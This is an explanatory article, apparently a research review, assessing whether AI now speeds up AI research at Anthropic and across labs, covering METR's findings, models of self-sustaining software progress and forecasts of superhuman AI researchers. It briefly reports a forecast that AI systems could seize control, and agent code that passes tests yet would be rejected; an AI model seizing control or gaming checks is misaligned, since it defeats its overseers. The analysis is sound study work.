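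Anthropic's spending gives a rough indication of which row of the table applies. Research compute was already growing quickly before October 2025 and contributed to the earlier rate of progress, so it can explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster. The company's spending on all computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and reached an estimated $6.8 billion in 2025. At that pace, it would have reached an annual rate of about $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The actual rate, according to You, was close to $40 billion, about a quarter above the trend. If research kept the same share of the total, the second row is the closest match, and it attributes 84 percent of the acceleration to labour.

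This check could easily be wrong, because the 2025 figure comes from press reports and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the research share has changed. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in the year to the third quarter, so customers may well have taken a growing share of the chips, which would weaken Tadepalli's case further. The case would be stronger if Anthropic had moved chips from customers to research. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish regular figures on how they allocate their compute, and its own figures would do much to settle the dispute.

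Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. Suppose Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. Without AI, it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, so it is fair to credit AI with the gains from both, and METR's 80 percent could be right. But if a government had capped research compute, the gain from the extra chips would have disappeared even though the AI was just as good. Tadepalli has this second case in mind, since he concludes that his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

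### What a doubling implies about researchers

The formula describes software progress, but METR measured capability, which also depends on training compute. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this makes a doubling harder to achieve than it looks. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute doubles 4.6 times a year, with 2 doublings from hardware and 2.6 from algorithms. For effective compute to grow twice as fast while hardware growth stays the same, algorithms have to supply 7.2 doublings a year, 2.8 times their old pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

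She next assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that compute stays on its old path. The increase in labour must then be the square of the increase in software progress, or between 4 and 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month to hold the new pace. Her final guess is about 10 times, which she notes agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, they reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

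The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and earlier studies of individual productivity found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also reached a very different figure by similar reasoning. In April it put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold and said that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or 40-fold. Greenblatt's formula, applied directly to overall progress, gives 3.5-fold. Because estimates of the gain needed to double progress differ this much, nobody can infer staff productivity from a laboratory's speed, or speed from productivity, with any confidence.

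By Tadepalli's argument, if compute rose in step with labour, researchers would need to get only 2.8 times as much done to make algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times for Anthropic's researchers, which was based on data on code up to mid-2026.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind examined its own research and reported a different result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

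Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

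Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he said that recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

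The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. AI could account for a large part of this year's progress even if the total is no larger than last year's, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Something may also have changed between October and the end of November, though seven weeks is a short time to detect a new trend. Or the standards may differ, since a safety report has to define what it measures, while an executive in an interview can call something a major factor without giving a number. The October report is the better evidence on whether progress has sped up, but it is a company's account of itself, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of Google DeepMind.

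Its finding limits what can be inferred from Anthropic's report. AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet only Anthropic reports that progress has sped up. Either Anthropic's models help more with the parts of research that matter, or the companies use their models differently, or one of the two measurements is inaccurate. METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, is consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than the industry as a whole.

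### Time horizons

METR's measure of time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, covers a longer period. METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. It has since added longer tasks to the test and removed some flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* now puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

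This is a clear acceleration, but it began too early for AI systems doing research to have caused it. In March 2024 the time horizon was about four minutes, and a model limited to tasks that short is not much help in designing its successor. The more likely cause is a change in how people trained the models. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to drive it. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and laboratories train them with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

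That kind of gain can run out. Laboratories could increase reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small part of their computing budgets, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027. The horizons that Anthropic cites did grow more slowly in the second year, eightfold compared with about 22-fold in the first, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The data also end in early 2026, before most of the period in which METR thinks AI became the main cause.

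### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI speeds up research in general, discoveries should be arriving faster in fields where they can be counted. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. It counts all discoveries, whether or not anyone credits AI, which avoids disputes over attribution. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

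Security showed by far the sharpest change:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by late June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August |

AI found many of the flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of open-source software. At Microsoft, only about 1 percent of the reports mention AI, so either researchers don't always disclose its use or AI isn't the only cause of the increase. The extra flaws may matter less than the old ones. Of the 15 cURL flaws with some sign of AI use, 12 had the lowest severity rating. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers are known to use rose only 10 percent over the previous six months, while the number of all recorded flaws rose 45 percent. However, attacks can come months or years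 after a flaw becomes public.

METR found a likely but smaller acceleration in mathematics. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but not every paper reports a discovery. To measure discoveries more directly, METR checked several famous lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped to solve, at least in part, in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It called this weak evidence.

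METR saw no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to AI research. It followed seven records, including those for two contests to train a small network quickly, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial optimisation program. Better software has added about 50 Elo points a year to Stockfish's strength since 2013, and that rate has not increased. In one of the training contests, the NanoGPT speedrun, five contributions were credited to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the progress. In the other, which uses the CIFAR-10 set of small images, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time by about 23 percent, which is not unusual for that contest.

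METR finds this puzzling because other researchers had reported that a simple AI system could beat the best known results on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. It suggests a few explanations. People have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to speed up chess programs. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than at others. Laboratories also have a strong reason to keep better training methods secret, whereas people who find security flaws usually report them so that someone can fix them.

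Secrecy could explain why this result differs from METR's own findings at Anthropic, and some laboratories also restrict how much their public models will help with frontier AI development. But secrecy can't explain the Stockfish result, because Stockfish's contributors work in the open and can use the same coding agents as everyone else. The algorithm results are a reason to doubt that AI speeds up every kind of technical research, and they are the strongest public evidence against a general acceleration, at least up to August.

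### What benchmark trends can miss

A benchmark needs tasks with clear answers, so it leaves out much of what makes a model useful in research. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that in about half the cases where an AI agent's code passed the automatic tests, the people who maintain the software would not have accepted it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the time-horizon test has become a standard gauge of AI progress but isn't designed well enough for that role.

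If half of the passing solutions were always useless, benchmark scores would exaggerate how good the models are but could still show correctly how quickly they improve. The scores would misrepresent the rate of improvement if the gap between them and the models' real usefulness changed. The tasks that suit reinforcement learning are also the ones that go into benchmarks, so as laboratories do more of this training, scores could rise faster while skills such as choosing a research question improve at the old rate. The index would then show an acceleration that a researcher at the company might hardly notice. METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that condition when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly.

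Benchmarks can also understate progress. A model that already solves 97 percent of a test can gain at most three more points, however much it improves, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that limit. Scores for the newest models then depend on the few tests that are still hard. This makes them the least certain scores, but they are also the ones needed to judge whether the pace of progress has changed.

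## When the loop would sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that pace could level off, fall back, or keep rising without any more staff or chips. The outcome depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement gives the laboratory a better model for research, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find.

### Ideas that get harder to find

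The economist Charles Jones published a model of this problem in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In its usual form, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of

δ × R^λ / A^β

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency.
- *R* is research effort.
- *λ* is the strength with which extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- *β* is the speed at which ideas get harder to find.
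- *δ* is a constant that sets the scale.

In a laboratory with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, *R* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows. To hold growth steady, the laboratory has to keep increasing its effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

When growth is steady, rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so *λ* times the growth of effort equals *β* times the growth of efficiency. The return to research, which is growth in efficiency divided by growth in effort, therefore equals *λ*/*β*. Researchers can estimate this ratio from past growth in efficiency and effort without knowing *λ* or *β* separately.

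If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency also determines the size of the workforce. A laboratory whose models need half as much computing power can run twice as many of them. Research effort then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

δ × A^(λ−β)

The table shows what happens if *λ* is 0.6 and efficiency starts out growing at 30 percent a year.

| β | Return to research | Growth rate after efficiency doubles | Growth rate after efficiency rises 1,000-fold | Outcome |
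|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 26% | 7.5% | Fading |
| 0.6 | 1 | 30% | 30% | Steady |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 32% | 60% | Accelerating |

AI does all the research in each of these laboratories, but progress accelerates only if the return to research is above 1. The three would be hard to tell apart at first, because a single doubling of efficiency changes their growth rates by only a few points.

### Estimates of the return to research

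Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI could do all the research, and compared how fast efficiency had doubled in different areas of software with the growth in research inputs. They estimated the return at between 1 and 4 and concluded that an explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden extended this work with a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Tadepalli compares their figures with others, including one from *Estimating idea production* (2024) by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

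| Study | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

The estimate for language models is the highest and the most relevant to frontier AI. But three of the five ranges extend below 1, and all the figures come from years when people did most of the research and their computing power for experiments grew every year. With a fixed stock of chips, additional AI systems doing research might achieve much less. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers on this from two versions of their model. Chan and colleagues say only that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion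 is possible, and these figures don't support a stronger claim.

A return above 1 might not be enough either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds the requirement that a laboratory must be able to divide its research among a fast-growing AI workforce. Tools such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, raise the number that can usefully work at once. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

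- If these tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In this model, a return below 1 still rules out an explosion, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion anyway. New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the existing ones know, so replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. Nobody has measured how fast coordination would improve after that.

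### The condition while people still do part of the work

Before full automation, research effort does not rise in proportion to efficiency. More efficient training gives the laboratory a more capable model, which then helps its researchers to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues find that progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × h × c > 1

- *r* is the return to research.
- *h* is the response of research effort to capability, meaning how much effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
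- *c* is the response of capability to efficiency, meaning how many ECI points a model gains as efficiency grows.

The condition above follows from the Jones model. When efficiency rises by 1 percent, ideas get harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by *β* percent. The better AI model also adds to research effort, which raises the growth rate by *λ* × *h* × *c* percent. Growth speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by *β* gives the condition, because *λ*/*β* is the return to research.

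Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They set *c* to 6.5, which means that 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, equivalent to 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The product then exceeds 1 if *h* is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching between them had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

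Nobody has measured *h* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the growth in uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from using AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, it comes to 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59.

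A loop with a strength of 0.59 can't sustain an acceleration, but a discovery that makes training 1 percent more efficient still leads to a total gain of about 2.4 percent.

### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. The table shows how the product changes when other plausible values go into their formula. The first row is from their paper, and the other rows are new calculations.

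| Change to the assumptions | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.67 |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 0.95 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Research effort grows sixfold a year instead of threefold | 0.36 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold and research effort sixfold | 0.75 |
| Researcher uplift is 2.5 instead of 4 | 0.38 |
| Uplift is 4, but labour makes up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

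With everything else held fixed, the product reaches 1 when efficiency grows about 6.5-fold a year. Published estimates range from less than threefold to tenfold, so the choice of estimate alone can change whether the loop would sustain itself.

Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They calculate its growth as a spending-weighted average of growth in people, experimental compute and AI researchers. For example, if a laboratory spends a tenth of its research budget on AI researchers and increases their number 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, effort grows about 4.3-fold. The product then falls to 0.44. Such an increase is not implausible, since OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding 100-fold in six months. However, dividing one growth rate by the other gives the true return only when growth is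 steady. A sudden rise in effort takes time to produce results, so the estimated return would be too low at first.

The fourfold uplift is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. With Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, the product falls to 0.38. Research effort also rises by less than researchers' productivity, because effort includes experimental compute as well as labour. If labour makes up a third of the total, a fourfold uplift raises effort only 1.6-fold, and the product falls to 0.19. The data are also mismatched, because the staff survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gain up to Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was well above the trend when it came out, so it may have scored higher than Opus 4.8, which would make the gain per point smaller.

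These corrections make acceleration look less likely, but averaging over all 16 points could obscure a recent change in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the next eight the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Anthropic's code output per person rose slowly at first and then much faster, which fits a rising response, though probably a less abrupt one than in this example. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

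*h* can also be estimated without staff surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that one more ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If a laboratory divides its money efficiently, *h* is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They had no data on the share, but Anthropic later reported using about 12 percent of its research and development compute for AI-driven research in one week of July. If the share of total research spending is also 12 percent, *h* is only 2 to 4 percent and the product is between 0.12 and 0.23.

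That is much lower than the estimate from the survey. Part of the difference may be that laboratories haven't yet adjusted their spending to what AI can do, in which case the share understates AI's value. The product could rise as AI takes over more of the work, and would be between 0.98 and 1.95 if a laboratory spent its whole research budget on AI researchers.

### Routes outside the main calculation

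More efficient software can also help research without making models more capable, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. In an extended version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add this effect to the strength of the loop. The effect could push the total above 1 even if the gain from more capable models alone did not. They think it is currently weak, since METR's agents ran out of useful improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

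Faster efficiency gains might also fail to speed up capability gains. If models approached a ceiling, further efficiency gains would make them cheaper without making them much better. Cunningham and colleagues see no sign of this so far, because the ECI has risen by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute over a very wide range. But if many algorithmic improvements work only in large training runs, extra efficiency and extra compute are not interchangeable, and we can infer little from this evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

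The money loop could strengthen the feedback by paying for chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with feedback between different fields of research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Because the result includes feedback through the wider economy, it doesn't show whether software progress could sustain itself on existing hardware.

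### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. With a fixed number of people and chips, software progress can help by letting AI do more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or do more work per unit of inference compute, which he calls efficiency. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

If AI comes to need much less computing power but learns few new tasks, a laboratory can have an enormous AI workforce and still have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much computing power as before, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. In that case, a laboratory with 1,000 people and enough chips to do the work of another 4,000 can never exceed the research output of 5,000 people, however many tasks AI learns.

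In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of work left to people shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The efficiency return is the growth in AI's output per unit of compute divided by the growth in research staff, both measured on a logarithmic scale. He estimates that output per unit of compute grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on that scale) and research staff 2.4-fold (0.86). The ratio is 1.07, so a doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

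The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. He then uses human completion times for METR's test tasks to estimate how much of the work consists of long tasks. By this estimate, every doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The calculation is

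(1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

- 1.93 is the yearly growth of the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to 6.9-fold.
- 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from software and not from extra training compute.
- 1.31 describes how quickly the remaining work shrinks as the horizon gets longer.
- 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.
- 0.86 is the growth in research staff.

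The result is 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges for each input.

| | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | | | 49% |

The efficiency return alone was too low in another 37 percent of simulations, the capability return alone in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

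Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which comes from older AI systems, and the model may have errors that changing the inputs cannot expose. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is probably the weaker of the two, since its return was lower in 80 percent of the simulations.

Even the efficiency return depends heavily on what Tadepalli counts. His figure for efficiency growth gives half its weight to the falling cost of running models and splits the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. One of the three includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and it is less than a tenth as large as any of the others. Without it, the efficiency return would be 1.26. When he counts experimental compute as a research input along with staff, he puts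 the growth of research inputs at 1.15, and the efficiency return falls to 0.80. His model also leaves out any shortage of experimental compute.

The capability return looks comfortably high, but the estimate is based on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and those 15 determine the estimate for long tasks. If Tadepalli had included all tasks longer than one hour, the return would have been about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than much real research, so AI's share of real research could be growing more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

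Tadepalli's result is consistent with the product of 0.59, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's recent strength, while he asks where recent trends would eventually lead if they continued. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks. In his model, this happens if efficiency also keeps improving fast enough.

### When laboratories learn from each other

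Tadepalli divides the industry's progress in efficiency by staff growth at the leading laboratories, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. He notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Using that figure instead would give a return of 4.4. Neither choice is obviously right, because laboratories learn from outsiders as well as from their own researchers.

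Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this exchange. He starts with one laboratory and gives it a reproduction number:

(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next model) / increase in difficulty

If an improvement could make research 8 percent more productive, but only half of that gain survives review, testing and training, the laboratory gets 4 percent. If the next improvement is 5 percent harder to find, the reproduction number is 4/5, or 0.8, and the benefits shrink with each generation of models. If better review preserved three quarters of the gain, the number would be 6/5, or 1.2, and the benefits would grow. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by clearing a bottleneck, without first reaching any particular level of AI capability.

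In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff or computing power doesn't change the reproduction number, because the laboratory makes more discoveries each year but also uses up the easy ideas faster. Progress can therefore be fast even when the number is below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, or slow when it is above.

An improvement at one laboratory can help others, whose discoveries may later help the first. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, so none could sustain an acceleration alone, but each improvement also passes on a quarter of its original effect to each of the other two. One unit of improvement at the first laboratory then leads to 0.6 units there and 0.25 at each of the others, or 1.1 in total. The next round produces 1.21 units and the one after that 1.33. If each improvement passed on only a tenth of its effect to each of the others, the total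 would shrink to 0.8, then 0.64.

For more complicated cases, Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix with one row and one column for each laboratory. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which improvements across the field eventually grow or shrink each round. The field amplifies its own progress if this factor is above 1, even if every laboratory's own number is below 1.

Burtsev compares three hypothetical research environments. In the closed one, improvements mostly stay inside each laboratory, and the leading laboratory is right at the threshold. In the open one, every laboratory is below the threshold, but exchange between laboratories is strong. In the third, rival groups of countries work harder but share less. He labels two levels of capability, at 50 and 80 percent of the way to the limit of the current research approach, as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

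| Environment | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | Years to the lower level | Years from the lower to the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The open environment has the lowest research effort but moves fastest between the two levels. Burtsev chose all the settings for illustration, so the years are not forecasts, and the comparison doesn't prove that openness speeds up real research. But it does show that measuring the loop inside one company could give the wrong answer for the industry. Three companies could each correctly report a strength of 0.6 while the field as a whole was accelerating.

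Nobody has measured how strongly improvements at one laboratory help the others. Ideas spread through published papers, shared software and people who change jobs. A company can also train its models on a competitor's outputs, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing. But much of the knowledge doesn't transfer. In Epoch AI's test, for example, Claude Fable 5 failed to match a new training method even though it had the paper. Laboratories also keep their best methods secret, and stricter secrecy would weaken the shared loop.

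A field could also fall back below the threshold. Burtsev assumes that ideas get harder to find as researchers near the limits of an approach, so any acceleration eventually ends unless someone discovers a new approach. In one scenario for a single research system, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and drops back below it well before the system reaches the lower level of capability, but feedback still cuts the time to that level from 24 years to 13. Feedback also shortens the time to the higher level from 96 years to 74 in a scenario where the number never exceeds 1.

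Crossing the threshold might not be noticeable at first. If the reproduction number were 1.1 and each improvement took half a year to contribute to the next, the effect of an improvement could grow by at most 21 percent a year. That would be hard to detect in an industry that already triples its computing power every year.

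## How fast the loop could run

Even if the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating on its own, it might take years to make much difference. Forecasters therefore have to estimate its speed separately, and their dates depend largely on how long they think people will remain necessary for AI development.

### Three courses of events

In one of the three futures Anthropic describes, progress levels off while today's models spread through the economy. This could happen if research judgement doesn't come from more compute and data and nobody finds a better design than the transformer, or if chips or electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because every ability it can measure is still improving along the same curve. That is fairly weak evidence, since growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off. Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the fall in the price of solar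 power, is sceptical of a sudden takeoff and made his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026).

In another future, AI does most of the work while people choose the goals and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future, and says that 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would be hard to achieve. By Amdahl's law, the part that only people can do must shrink to 1 percent of the original work for 100 people to do the work of 10,000, and to 0.1 percent for them to do the work of 100,000. Companies would have to keep finding and removing human bottlenecks such as code review.

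Or AI could take over the whole process. It would have to choose research directions about as well as the best people do. Computing power and efficiency would then set the pace, and people would mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic calls this plausible. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, gives at least a 60 percent chance that a model will train its successor autonomously by the end of 2028. That figure comes from X-Risk Daily, a news digest that credits an interview with Axios. His forecast is compatible with Anthropic's view if the period in which people set the direction is short.

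### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the most detailed recent forecast five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" once a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

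All the forecasters in the group now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

Other people have also moved their dates forward. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers the forecasting group Sentinel, which used to expect superhuman AI in 2031. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports new dates from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI systems could seize control within six to 12 months. In February, nine months before METR's assessment, METR's Thomas Kwa published a later date.

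| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI can replace human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Clark | A model trains its successor autonomously | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
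| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 |

The milestones differ, but that can't explain all the disagreement. Kwa gives the latest date, even though his milestone, which leaves 1 percent of the work to people, sounds less demanding than beating top experts at virtually everything.

### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a measure of progress, a level that counts as the milestone and a rate of growth. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to measure coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remaining gain takes to double. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

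doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Suppose uplift is now 3, the milestone requires an uplift of 33, and the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every six months. The gain has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings, or two years. If it doubles every nine months instead, the wait is three years. The wait is also three years if the gain doubles every six months but current uplift is only 1.5, because the gain then has to double six times. People who disagree about how much AI helps today can therefore differ by a year or more on when the milestone will be reached.

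The group's original method used METR's time horizons to predict when a company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues see two serious weaknesses in it: nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, and people disreagree strongly about whether the horizons will start doubling faster. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (170 hours) in about 15 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in about 30.

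For the November forecast, the group compared several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
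| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

Most of these methods start from data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the six were independent. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or Anthropic's staff overestimated their uplift, several of the dates would be too early.

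The February date needs particular caution. The group's full model simulates many possible futures, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's report. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance. If something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and keeping only the simulations that match doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which made growth less steep and moved the date later.

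### What moves the date most

The group's dates have shifted most with its assumption about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up before then. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group revised its estimates of how fast time horizons double and how long they need to be. The group brought its dates forward again in November 2026 because of METR's evidence of a larger speed-up, and by then it had reversed most of the delay it had added in December.

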